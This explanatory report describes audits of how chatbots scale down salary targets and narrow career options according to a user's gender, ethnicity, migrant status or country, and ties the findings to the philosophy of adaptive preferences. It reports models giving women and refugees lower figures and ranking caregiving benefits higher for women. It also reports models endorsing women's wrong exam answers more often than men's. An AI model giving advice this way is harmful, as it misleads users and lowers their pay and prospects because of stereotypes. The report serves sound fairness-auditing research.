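# Language model advice that scales down ambitions according to a user's inferred demographics

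## Personalized advice, audits and adaptive preferences

Many people now ask chatbots for advice about work and money, and a chatbot can fit its answer to whatever it knows or guesses about the person asking, which is often why people ask one. But several research groups have found that chatbots give different advice to people who differ only in a name, a pronoun, a stated gender or a disclosed disability, and that some of the differences amount to advice to aim lower. This matters beyond any single answer if people who hear such advice come to want less than they otherwise would. Philosophers call a preference that a person forms by adjusting to limited options an adaptive preference.

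Two marketing managers, each with ten years' experience and an offer from the same firm in the same city, might ask a chatbot what salary to request. Their messages are identical except that one ends "Thanks, Claire" and the other "Thanks, Matthew". If the chatbot regularly gives Claire the lower figure, the job and the candidates' records can't explain the difference. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran essentially this comparison on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all four gave lower figures to the women.

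### How a chatbot learns who is asking

Personalization means changing an answer according to information a system has or infers about the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of people who took relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days, also defines personalization to include information the system can infer.

The clearest source of demographic information is an explicit cue, a direct statement such as "I am a woman" or "I'm autistic". An implicit cue is a detail that lets a model guess the characteristic, such as the first name under a pasted email, a "she" in a reference letter, a mention of a husband, a turn of phrase or an occupation. *Implicit bias in LLMs*, an early study of GPT-4, put stereotypically gendered professions into 2,400 requests for financial advice to see whether the implied gender changed the answers.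 *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) calls answers that shift with this kind of guess "implicit personalization", and lists race, disability, income, gender and age among the characteristics on which earlier researchers had found models relying on stereotypes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) followed stereotyped hints with questions whose answer depends on who is asking, such as whether to rent or try to buy a home.

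Other information comes from outside the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues mention the pages where users can describe themselves (ChatGPT calls its version "custom instructions", Gemini "personal context"), data from connected apps, and memory, the information a chatbot keeps between conversations. Giving a model this information can be quite simple. In one arm of their experiment, software condensed each participant's intake questionnaire into a short description and placed it in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message. In another arm, the system prompt held a summary of the earlier sessions, which the researchers regenerated at the end of each day.

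A cue can stay in a model's memory after the conversation ends. Someone who mentions a pregnancy while asking about diet in March may ask about a pay rise in June, when the model still has the pregnancy in memory. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, who ran one of the early salary audits, thought that memory made this kind of bias a fundamental risk (quoted in FlowingData's *Salary negotiation bias from chatbots*, 2025).

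Voice is a newer source of demographic cues, and studies of it show why a model's ability to detect a characteristic should be tested separately from its tendency to use it. In *The Model Hears You* (2025), GPT-4o distinguished men's voices from women's with 97.7% accuracy, but the researchers had instructed it to propose a different salary to each, so the figure measures its ability to detect gender. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested speech models without such an instruction. They adapted strongly when the researchers stated the speaker's gender but made only limited use of the voice alone.

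### How many people ask for this kind of advice

About half of American adults (49%) used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Estimates of how many ask about money depend heavily on how the question is worded. WLRN's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) cites a JD Power survey of 4,000 people, 40% of whom had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports Gallup's finding that three-quarters of American adults had sought financial guidance in the past year and 18% of those had sought it from AI tools, or 13% to 14% of all adults. Gallup asked about a longer period, so timing cannot explain its lower figure. Perhaps many people who use a chatbot to stretch a grocery budget do not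 think of it as seeking guidance.

Based on both surveys, people with tighter finances may use these tools somewhat more. The largest group of AI users in JD Power's data was people the company labels "overextended", who are a bit over budget and carry some debt. Among guidance-seekers in Gallup's survey, 21% of those who were financially stressed had used AI, compared with 15% of those whose finances supported the life they wanted. The difference is modest but relevant to adaptive preferences, which people form under constraint.

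Usage records give the best view of how people actually use chatbots for career advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance, meaning advice on what the user in particular should do. Of those, 26% concerned work and careers and 11% personal finance, or roughly 10,000 and 4,000 conversations. These are small shares of the traffic, but they would represent a large number of people if scaled up to everyone who uses a chatbot. The count excludes general questions, such as what marketing managers earn in Chicago, which may inform the same decisions.

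Many young people use chatbots for advice about college and careers. *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* (Prothero, 2026) describes a survey of more than 5,000 American high school students, about half of whom used AI to help choose a college. In Britain, nearly a fifth of respondents to the Prospects Early Careers Survey had used generative AI for careers advice, according to the Institute of Student Employers article *Graduates pivot careers due to AI and job automation*. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, which included help with important decisions.

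### How an audit works

In an audit, a researcher sends a model many requests that are identical except for one cue about the user. The method comes from older experiments in which social scientists mailed employers matching CVs under different names. The researcher writes a request from an invented user (the persona) and keeps the job, experience, city and wording the same in every version. Because a language model chooses its words partly by chance, the same request can produce a different figure each time. The researcher therefore sends each version many times and compares the two distributions of answers.

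The Next Web (2025) reported a widely shared example in which OpenAI's o3 model suggested that a woman ask for $280,000 and that a man with the same profile ask for $400,000. A single pair of answers is not enough to show whether that gap is typical of the model or a fluke.

Comparing one answer for each name is an unreliable test for bias. Suppose an unbiased model answers $140,000, $150,000 or $160,000 with equal probability, whoever asks. If Claire and Matthew each send one request, Claire will get the lower figure one time in three, and a reporter who sees only that pair could mistake chance for bias. Now suppose the model is biased and takes $2,000 off every answer it gives Claire. She will still get the higher figure one time in three. With 1,000 answers for each name, chance typically makes the two averages differ by only about $365, so a $2,000 gap stands out clearly.

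With 10,000 repeated answers per group, even a gap of $300 would pass an ordinary test of statistical significance, so careful studies also report an effect size. The usual one is Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the answers (their standard deviation). In the invented example, d is about 0.24. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

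The other statistical hazard is testing many things at once. If a researcher compares 25 items of advice at the usual 5% threshold, one or two will look significant even if there are no real differences. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.002. Born and colleagues, who had models rank 25 employment terms, applied this correction.

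Stating the user's gender outright, as in "I am a woman", is unambiguous, but few people open a salary question that way. A first name is more natural, but it can also suggest ethnicity, age or class. Born and colleagues used several names of each gender so that no single name could drive the result. They also kept to stereotypically White names, and concede that this reduces the problem without removing it. Some researchers add a version with no gender cue, which shows whether the model lowers its figure for women or raises it for men.

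Because an audit holds the question fixed, it can measure only the label effect, the part of a group difference that arises because the model answers the same question differently when told the user's group. Women and men may also get different advice because they ask different questions, mention different worries or name different starting figures. Researchers need real people's messages to observe this question effect. An audit's results also apply only to the model versions tested, and companies replace those every few months.

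### What makes a preference adaptive

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable to argue against a common form of utilitarianism, which holds that the best social choice is the one that most satisfies people's wants. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he could not have them, so it seems wrong to justify giving the grapes to someone else by citing his wants.

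Elster's definition depends on how the preference came about. The fox's taste changed without deliberation or awareness, to spare him frustration. Elster distinguishes this from the deliberate self-training of a Stoic who resolves to want only what is within reach, and from learning, as when someone tries both city and country life and settles on the country. One practical sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the option becomes available. The fox would probably find the grapes sweet if he could reach them, whereas the person who has lived in both places would stay in the country even if a flat in the city came free. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, sums up the charge against adaptive preferences as a lack of autonomy, meaning that they are not properly the person's own.

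The economist Amartya Sen approached adaptive preferences through poverty. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) and elsewhere, he describes people in lasting hardship, such as a landless labourer or a housewife dominated by her husband, who learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop desiring what they have no prospect of getting. An economist who measured their well-being by how far their desires were met would conclude that they were doing tolerably well. Sen objects mainly to that measurement, and he proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. The psychology also differs from the fox's. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, an article on young people who had turned down higher education, contrasts the after-the-fact rationalizing that Elster described with the self-abnegation that concerned Sen and the philosopher Martha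 Nussbaum. Sen's labourer has stopped thinking of what she lacks as something for her, but she need not think it worthless.

*Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) applies the argument to cases close to this report's subject. One is Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln. She earned less than the men and lacked their chance of promotion, but she did not protest because she accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum does not consider adaptation bad in itself, since a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird has adapted without being harmed. Explaining what is wrong in Jayamma's case requires a view of what people are entitled to, which Nussbaum provides with a list of central capabilities.

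Serene Khader's definition of adaptive preferences includes a standard of harm. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader argues that outsiders should worry about preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and that the person could be expected to change under better conditions and after some scrutiny. Khader does not treat the people who hold them as generally lacking autonomy. By contrast, Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* uses the term neutrally for any preference that a person has brought into line with the feasible options, and argues that many of these are fully rational and worth pursuing.

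Elster's and Khader's definitions can classify the same preference differently. Suppose a well-paid manager ranks flexible hours above promotion. Elster would ask whether she unknowingly formed that preference because promotion seemed out of reach, and whether she would keep it if promotion became possible. Khader probably wouldn't count it as adaptive, since a comfortable professional with flexible hours is hardly falling short of basic flourishing. Many of the audits use personas with good jobs. If those users' preferences are adaptive, they are so in roughly Elster's sense, and showing that they are also bad for the person takes a separate argument. The broad definition, a preference that someone formed by adjusting to limited options and might not hold if they had had wider ones, leaves open whether the preference is bad for the person.

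### Three forms of scaled-down advice

A language model's advice can lower the target a user aims for. The standard example is the salary to ask for in a pay negotiation. A lowered salary target is the easiest kind to measure and the easiest for a user to notice, since a marketing manager, for example, can look up what other marketing managers earn.

Option narrowing is the loss of useful suggestions from an answer once the model has information about the user. For example, the model may leave out a relocation package or a graduate programme. To detect this, researchers have to let the model answer freely and count the options it suggests. A user has almost no way of noticing the omission, because the remaining suggestions may all be sensible.

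Advice can also change which goals come first, by giving two users the same options in a different order. Born and colleagues found that models ranked parental leave and remote work near the top for women and stock options near the top for men. Their ranking task detects this reordering well but cannot detect option narrowing, because every answer had to include all 25 terms. Reordering is also the hardest of these changes to call a loss, since a particular user may value remote work more than equity. Born and colleagues object to the models putting caregiving benefits forward for women who had said nothing about their families or their wishes, not to the benefits themselves.

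### What the charge of entrenchment requires

Born and colleagues also describe how unequal advice and adaptive preferences might reinforce each other. A model learns from text what women and men have tended to want, and some of those preferences formed in response to workplaces that penalized mothers or rarely promoted women. If the model then recommends what women want on average to a woman who hasn't said what she wants, it may help preserve both the preference and the conditions that produced it. This can happen only if five claims are all true.

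1. Models respond to the cue. Over many repetitions, the answers to Claire and to Matthew differ by more than chance would produce.
2. The change lowers or narrows ambition. Different advice is not necessarily smaller advice, and a model could in principle respond to a woman's name by telling her to ask for more.
3. It happens with the cues that real users give. A strong reaction to "I am a woman" would matter less if people seldom write that and the model ignores the hints they do leave.
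4. People act on the advice. Born and colleagues did not test this. Coacci (2025), in *A quarter of Gen Zers have followed ChatGPT’s career advice*, reports a survey figure that suggests some do, but following advice in general is not the same as lowering a salary request because a chatbot named a lower number.
5. The results shape later preferences. Claire asks for less, gets less, and after some years regards the smaller salary or the narrower job as what she wanted, in a way that wider options at the start would have prevented.

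## Experiments on salary targets

The simplest audits ask a model for one number, the salary a user should request, and test whether a cue about the user lowers it. Several have found lower numbers for women, usually by a small margin, but one very large test found no gender difference. Migrant status and country have affected the number more than gender has.

### ChatGPT in 2024

Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, audited four versions of ChatGPT, from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each request asked what opening salary offer to make in a negotiation between Google and a recent graduate it was about to hire as a program manager in the San Francisco Bay Area. The researchers varied the graduate's pronouns, university and major, and wrote every request once as the graduate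 and once as a hiring manager. This produced 7,600 different requests, and each version of ChatGPT answered each of them 13 times. The 395,200 queries cost $107.60 in total, so this kind of test is affordable.

When the graduate asked, all four versions gave a higher average figure to "he/him" than to "she/her". The journal version of *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* gives these differences:

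| ChatGPT version | "He" average minus "she" average, graduate asking | "He" average minus "she" average, employer asking | Graduate's median minus employer's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | $847 | $331 | $7,500 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | $783 | −$339 | $20,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | $1,324 | $132 | $25,000 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $809 | −$551 | $23,000 |

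The gaps for prompts written in the graduate's voice are all statistically significant, but they come to about 1% of the salary. The models mostly answered in steps of $5,000, so GPT-4o's average gap of $809 is equivalent to about one answer in six being a single step lower for women. GPT-4o's median answer was $140,000 for men and $135,000 for women, so reporting only medians would make the gap look about six times as large as the average one.

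When prompts were written in the employer's voice, none of the gaps between "he" and "she" were statistically significant under the study's unusually strict threshold. The two gaps that favoured women, on the January 2024 GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4o, would have been significant under an ordinary threshold, even after correction for the number of comparisons.

Geiger and colleagues also sent requests that left out the pronoun sentence. Among requests written in the graduate's voice, these got the lowest average figure from every version. Stating "he/him" raised the average by $1,452 to $3,203, and stating "she/her" raised it by $326 to $2,356, although the increase for "she/her" was too small to pass the threshold on the two newest versions. Taken at face value, this means ChatGPT raised its figures more for men rather than lowering them for women. But people who volunteer their pronouns differ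 from people who don't in ways other than gender, and a model may have learned those differences too. The largest pronoun gap in the study, $3,936 on the January 2024 GPT-3.5, was between users who stated "they/them" and users who stated no pronouns.

Whether the graduate or the employer was asking affected the suggested salary far more than the candidate's pronoun did. GPT-4o's median figure was $23,000 higher when the graduate asked, for the same person and the same job. This may be sensible, since employees usually open high and employers low. It also means that the figure is advice on how to bargain and not simply an estimate of the candidate's worth, which would not depend on who asked.

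The choice of model version made a similar difference. At the median, GPT-4o told graduates to ask for more than the June 2023 GPT-3.5 did, by $25,000 according to the paper's text and $35,500 according to its table. At the time, ChatGPT switched users to an older model when they reached their usage limit on a newer one. For a woman who reached that limit, the switch could therefore lower the recommended salary more than stating her pronouns would.

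Majors and universities also changed the salary targets. Compared with a request that named no major, computer science raised the target by about $6,000 on average across the four versions, and history lowered it by about $12,600. An invented major, "Xyzzy", lowered it by about $2,000, less than economics or nursing did. Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels, raised it more than the University of California, Los Angeles did. Some of these cues also hint at race. Naming Salish Kootenai College, a tribal college, lowered the June 2023 model's target by $4,701, more than five times that model's gap between men and women. The same college lowered GPT-4 Turbo's target by only $288.

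### A question with no correct answer

Many fairness tests compare a model's answers with an answer key, but Geiger and colleagues chose a question that has none. Public data on what Google pays a particular kind of new graduate is thin, and even perfect data would not determine the right opening offer, which also depends on how hard the candidate should push. An auditor therefore can't mark an answer of $135,000 as wrong, but can vary a detail that ought not to matter and see whether the answer changes.

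Deciding which factors should not affect a salary target is a moral and legal judgment. For gender, Geiger and colleagues adopted the principle behind anti-discrimination law, that the target should stay the same when only the gender changes. They applied no such rule to universities and majors, which employers routinely consider, and only measured their effects. They do ask whether a graduate's university should still affect the salary offer once the employer has decided to hire.

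A gap found in this way shows that the model is inconsistent, but not which answer is worse. Suppose ChatGPT tells a woman to open at $135,000 and a man at $140,000, and Google would have paid either of them $138,000. The woman has probably lost $3,000, while the man has only invited a counteroffer. But if the recruiter dislikes high opening bids, the man may have received the worse advice. The lower figure probably does more harm in most negotiations, but an audit cannot establish this.

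The facts about discrimination also don't settle what salary a woman should ask for. Geiger and colleagues point out that women and minorities often bargain less aggressively because employers penalize them for bargaining aggressively, and that this becomes a self-reinforcing cycle. A cautious adviser might suggest a lower figure because of that penalty, while another might expect the employer to undervalue the woman and suggest a higher figure to compensate. A model with an accurate picture of the labour market could therefore adjust its advice in either direction, so "the model is only reflecting reality" does not explain why the adjustment should be downward.

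Geiger and colleagues present their results as "matters of concern" for others to investigate, and say that even finding no discrimination would not have certified ChatGPT as fair. They think the burden of proof now falls on anyone who wants to rely on it for this task.

### More models and more identities

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, extended the salary test to models from several companies and to ethnicity and migrant status. The system prompt instructed the model to advise the user on negotiating salary in an upcoming interview. The user then stated an identity in one sentence, named the job as junior or senior "Specialist" in one of five fields (business administration, engineering, law, medicine or social sciences), and asked what annual base salary to request as an initial offer. The user also told the model to reply with only a dollar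 figure. The job was in Denver, Colorado, in 2024. The researchers chose Denver because they considered it more typical than the Bay Area, where technology salaries are very high.

The researchers ran each combination 30 times on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B. They compared women with men, four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) with each other, and three kinds of migrant (expatriate, migrant and refugee) with each other. With ten pairs of identities for each of ten jobs, they made 400 comparisons across the four models and found a significant difference in 111. Mixtral had the most (34 of 100), followed by Qwen (30), Claude (26) and GPT-4o Mini (21). The researchers report no correction for multiple tests in this count. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 significant results, so it probably explains some of the 111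 but not most of them.

When the models' suggestions differed between groups, they tended to suggest lower salaries to women than to men, lower salaries to people of colour and Hispanic people, and higher salaries to expatriates and lower ones to refugees. The news coverage concentrated on women, but only 40 of the 400 comparisons were by sex, and they gave some of the weaker results. Claude 3.5 Haiku's suggestions differed significantly between women and men in four of the ten jobs (both levels of medicine, junior business administration and senior law), and GPT-4o Mini's did in one, senior medicine. Claude's suggestions differed by migrant status in nine of the ten jobs and GPT-4o Mini's in all ten.

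This may be because the migrant labels seem to carry more information about the job. "Expatriate" suggests a professional whose company sent them abroad, and "refugee" suggests someone whose qualifications an American employer may not recognize. Either guess may be wrong about the person asking. This is statistical discrimination, which means treating an individual according to a group average. The request makes it easy because it doesn't mention a degree, employer or years of experience that could contradict the guess.

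Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the identities with the highest and lowest average salary figures into a "male Asian expatriate" and a "female Hispanic refugee". The man's figures were significantly higher in 35 of 40 comparisons. The paper plots the average salaries but doesn't give the numbers, so the size of the gap in dollars is unclear. Because the researchers built this pair from the extremes of their earlier results, it shows how far the differences can accumulate rather than what a typical user would encounter. They acknowledge that few people would state all three characteristics in one message, though a chatbot's memory could combine them.

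### The same identities on a knowledge test

Before asking about salaries, Sorokovikova and colleagues tested whether the identities affected the models' accuracy on MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They used 1,800 questions in 18 subjects and made 720 comparisons between identities. Only five showed a significant difference in accuracy, and two of those remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On this test alone, the models would have appeared to treat everyone alike.

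The contrast with the salary results is striking, but the comparison is imperfect because the two experiments differed in both the task and who had the identity. The exam prompts assigned the identity to the model ("You are a female"), whereas in the salary test the user had the identity. The exam therefore shows that a model playing a Hispanic person answers about as well as a model playing a White one, but not how the model treats a Hispanic user.

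In a third experiment, the user stated a sex, gave an answer to an exam question and asked whether it was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the model accepted the woman's answer more often than the man's, including when the answer was wrong. Sorokovikova and colleagues suspect that training has made models more agreeable towards groups that are often stereotyped. If so, the same model may tell a woman that her wrong answer is right and that she should ask for a lower salary. They ran each question only once, so the experiment needs repeating.

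Equal exam scores are weak evidence that a model gives equal advice. A well-trained model tends to give the one right answer to an exam question whoever is asking, but a salary question has many defensible answers, so a small cue about the user can decide which one the model gives. Sorokovikova and colleagues recommend the pay gap as a better measure of bias, and it surely is for advice. But a company could train a model to give everyone the same salary figure without changing how it advises people on anything else.

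### The $400,000 man and the $280,000 woman

The best-known figures on this subject, the two from OpenAI's o3, are not in any of these audits. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) used them to illustrate its report on *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, but the paper does not list o3 among its models. The university's announcement, THWS's *Artificial Intelligence Gives Women Lower Salary Advice* (2025), came out two weeks before that article and does not mention them either.

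The Next Web credits its screenshots to Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the paper's four authors, who told the outlet that changing two letters in the request had made a difference of $120,000 a year. Yamshchikov most likely ran the two requests separately, as a demonstration. The Next Web does not report how many times he ran them. It also reports that the researchers tested advice on career choices and goal-setting, but the paper contains no such experiments.

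As the example spread, people took it for the study's main finding. In CBS News' *Ruth AI tool seeks to eliminate gender wage gap*, Valerie Chapman, who founded an AI career adviser for women, recalls a 2025 study "in Berlin" in which a man seeking a job as a doctor got the $400,000 figure. In Birchtree's *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*, the blogger went back to the paper, saw that its gaps were much smaller, and wrongly assumed that The Next Web had picked the most extreme values. The blogger then put the request to o3, believing it to be the model in the study, and o3 gave the woman the higher figure. This too was a single test, as the blogger acknowledged.

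CBS News also reports that Nici Sweaney, who runs a company called AI Her Way, asked Claude how to price a new consultancy package. Claude suggested $85,000 and a pitch that presented the work as a collaboration. Sweaney then asked what it would say if she were a 52-year-old white man. Claude suggested $150,000 to $250,000, with a pitch about leadership and transforming the client's organization. CBS News does not say which version of Claude she used.

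These exchanges prove only that the models can produce such answers, and people are more likely to share a shocking pair of screenshots than a dull one. Sweaney also changed gender, race and age together, in the same conversation, and her second question practically invited Claude to revise its answer. Reversing the exchange, with a man who later claims to be a woman, would help test the effect of that question. If the second price were still higher, the follow-up question would be the cause.

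Still, the wording angered Sweaney most. She found it softer and less definite about what she could achieve for the client. The salary audits could not have picked this up because they accepted only a dollar figure.

### Bare numbers and thin profiles

Geiger and colleagues and Sorokovikova and colleagues both told the models to reply with only a number. This makes hundreds of thousands of answers easy to compare, but few people use a chatbot that way, and the format may hide the reasoning behind a figure. When the blogger at Birchtree let o3 explain its figure for the woman, the explanation included a "gender-pay-gap buffer", which meant opening 5% to 10% above the 75th percentile of local salaries to offset the fact that female physicians earn some 15% to 20% less than male ones. A woman who read that explanation could judge the reasoning for herself. One answer cannot show that explanations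 usually push the figure up, so it would be worth running an audit that compared the same requests with and without an explanation.

Both teams also told the models very little about the candidate. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *When AI Sets Wages*, provided much more detail. They took 60,000 real profiles from an online freelance marketplace, with each person's services, skills, experience and location, and asked eight models to set an hourly rate. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B. To vary gender, the researchers removed any existing sign of it, then either added a typical woman's or man's first name from the freelancer's country to the start of the profile or left the name out.

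The researchers found no significant gender difference for any model, occupation, level of experience or price range. Asking for the rate to be adjusted for the freelancer's gender did not produce one either. A gap appeared only when the researchers asserted that one sex charged much more and insisted that the rate reflect this. GPT-4o then gave men 19.8% more or women 22.2% more, depending on which sex the instruction favoured. A model with no gender gap by default can evidently produce a large one if the user hints strongly enough, which is another reason to be wary of Sweaney's exchange.

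Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gender gap in Cohen and colleagues' audit, but Born and colleagues, who also used first names, found that it gave women lower salary figures. Improvements in newer models therefore don't explain the difference, which must come from the task. A full profile may leave a model less to guess from a name. The framing of the question may also matter, since Cohen and colleagues asked for the right rate for someone else, while the other audits had the user ask what to request. Geiger and colleagues' results fit this second explanation, because their gap in favour of men was reliable only when the graduate was the one asking. An audit could tell the two explanations apart by giving a model the same full profile and varying whether users ask for themselves or for someone else.

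Location had a large effect on the recommended rates. GPT-4o recommended an average of $71.12 an hour for American profiles, and $32.81 for the same profiles when the researchers changed the country to the Philippines. For profiles originally from the Philippines, the average rose from $19.07 to $39.40 when they changed the country to the United States. The gap for these profiles shrank from 107% to 54% when the researchers asked the model to disregard location, and to 25% when they used a stronger instruction. Age also changed the rates by up to 46%, and those differences persisted even under strong instructions.

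Local prices matter, since a freelancer in Manila who charged San Francisco rates might get no work, but clients can buy most of these services from anywhere. Cohen and colleagues point out that remote work could bring pay in different countries closer together, but not if freelancers let such models set their rates. Of all the results on pay, this is perhaps the clearest case of a model recommending low rates to people who already earn little.

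In the freelance data, freelancers charged $23.60 an hour on average, while the models' average suggested rates ranged from $30.72 to $45.77. A model's suggested rates can therefore be lower for one group than for another and still be higher than what most people in the first group charge now. An audit that compares only the two groups' suggested rates will not detect this increase over current rates.

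### Evidence from neighbouring tasks

Language models often give men and women the same salary when they describe invented workers. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), GPT-4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral generated workers in 41 occupations. In the 25 occupations where official figures allowed a comparison, the typical gap between men's and women's pay was zero for three of the models and only $750 for Gemini. These models seem to base pay on occupation when they describe a worker, so absorbed statistics about women's pay don't seem to be enough to explain why models give women lower salary targets. Their advice may draw on something else, such as what they have learned about how women and men negotiate.

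A model that favours women in hiring may still suggest lower salaries for them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested how 13 models screened applicants who differed by gender. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, while the models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical résumés under women's and men's names. The models rated the women as more qualified and more worth hiring but proposed lower pay for them. A company that has checked its model for hiring bias therefore still has to check the model's salary advice.

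Some broader tests found very little bias. Vohra and Ravikiran ran a preregistered replication on hiring, lending and medical triage, committing to their comparisons before collecting data. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned tests was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and whether the model rated or ranked applicants affected the results about as much as the applicants' names did. The same paper describes an earlier audit of hiring and salary recommendations, with over 750,000 requests, that favoured White women's names. Because results vary so much with the task, a single audit should be quoted with caution as evidence of what AI tells women.

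Results may also vary from month to month. Companies have since replaced the models that Geiger et al. and Sorokovikova et al. tested, and Geiger et al. remarked that their study was in one sense obsolete after a month. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested whether results hold over time under the same model name. It sent five models identical requests on 14 September and 18 October, asking for sums of money for company founders rather than salaries. On four of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no demographic effect changed significantly after correction. On the fifth, Claude Fable 5.1, the effect of a female founder's name did change, and the overall spread of answers grew from €55,000 to €88,000.

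## Experiments on goals and options

Some people get company shares, relocation money or the best clients as well as a salary, often only because they asked. An adviser who mentions these options to one person and not to another could change a career without suggesting a lower salary. Some researchers have therefore tested which goals a chatbot puts first and which options it leaves out.

### Two audits of negotiation advice

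The most detailed evidence on goals comes from Born and colleagues, who ran two audits with 86,000 requests. In the first, they collected 6,000 answers and let the model respond in its own way. They based the requests on what mid-career and senior professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two American universities. Each persona explicitly stated a gender, was 35 or 45 years old, and worked as a marketing manager, a computer and information systems manager or a management consultant. The requests gave little other information, which left the model a lot of room to choose its advice. The article's main text does not name the model used in this audit, so the results are hard to compare with others.

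Men got higher salary recommendations than women in all six pairings of job and age. The average gap was $2,408.

Born and colleagues preregistered the second audit. They sent 20,000 requests to each of four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini). The requests indicated gender only through first names and matching pronouns. Each model had to give a target salary and a salary range, then rank 25 employment terms from most to least important.

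All four models recommended higher targets for men, by $5,820 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. The models contributed equal numbers of answers, so excluding Claude would reduce the average gap to roughly $2,500. Born and colleagues therefore put more weight on the consistent direction than on the average. Cohen's d ranged from 0.14, below the conventional threshold for a small effect, to 0.56, a medium effect.

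The two audits can't show whether a name lowers a woman's target more than the words "I am a woman" do. The average gap was larger in the second audit, which used names, but the audits also differed in their format and models.

The models also gave men wider salary ranges, by $2,961 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested a range $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women, and GPT-5.4-mini suggested $57,618 and $55,093. Born and colleagues interpret a wider range as more freedom in what to pursue. Part of the difference may arise because models set the range as a percentage of the target, which makes it wider for anyone with a higher target. A wider range can also extend lower, so width alone doesn't make the advice better.

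### Which terms the models put forward

The open-ended answers in the first audit contained 139,151 employment terms, or about 23 per answer. Born and colleagues used software and manual checks to sort them into categories, and then counted how often each category came up for women and for men. Ordinary items such as retirement and health benefits came up about equally. The differences were in the less standard ones:

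| Employment term | Share of mentions in answers to women | Share of mentions in answers to men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Childcare support | 80% | 20% |
| Parental leave | 69% | 31% |
| Mental health support and wellness programmes | 68% | 32% |
| Stock options or equity | 39% | 61% |
| Severance package | 36% | 64% |
| Client engagement | 11% | 89% |

These percentages are shares of the times the model mentioned something, not shares of users. For childcare support, 80% of the mentions were in answers to women. Suppose the model had mentioned it in only 100 of 6,000 answers, half of which went to women. Then it would appear in 80 of the 3,000 answers to women, or fewer than 3%, and in 20 of the 3,000 answers to men. If the model had mentioned it in 3,000 answers, it would appear in 2,400 of the answers to women and 600 of the answers to men. In both cases women would hear about it four times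 as often as men, but the effect on a typical user would be very different.

The ranking task in the second audit avoids this problem because every answer had to place all 25 terms. Born and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so an even chance has odds of 1. An odds ratio above 1 means that the models tended to rank the term higher for women than for men, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse. The last column below converts each odds ratio into the chance that a term makes the top ten for a woman, assuming it has an even chance for a man.

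| Employment term | Odds ratio, women relative to men | Chance for a woman if a man's is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 42% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
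| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | 38% |

After a Bonferroni correction, the models ranked ten of the 25 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference, although a similar category had leaned towards women in the open-ended answers. The count of 24 significant terms exaggerates the number of separate biases, because one term can rise in a ranking only if another falls. A model that only moved remote work and parental leave up the list for women would push other terms down, and with 80,000 answers even a slight shift is statistically significant.

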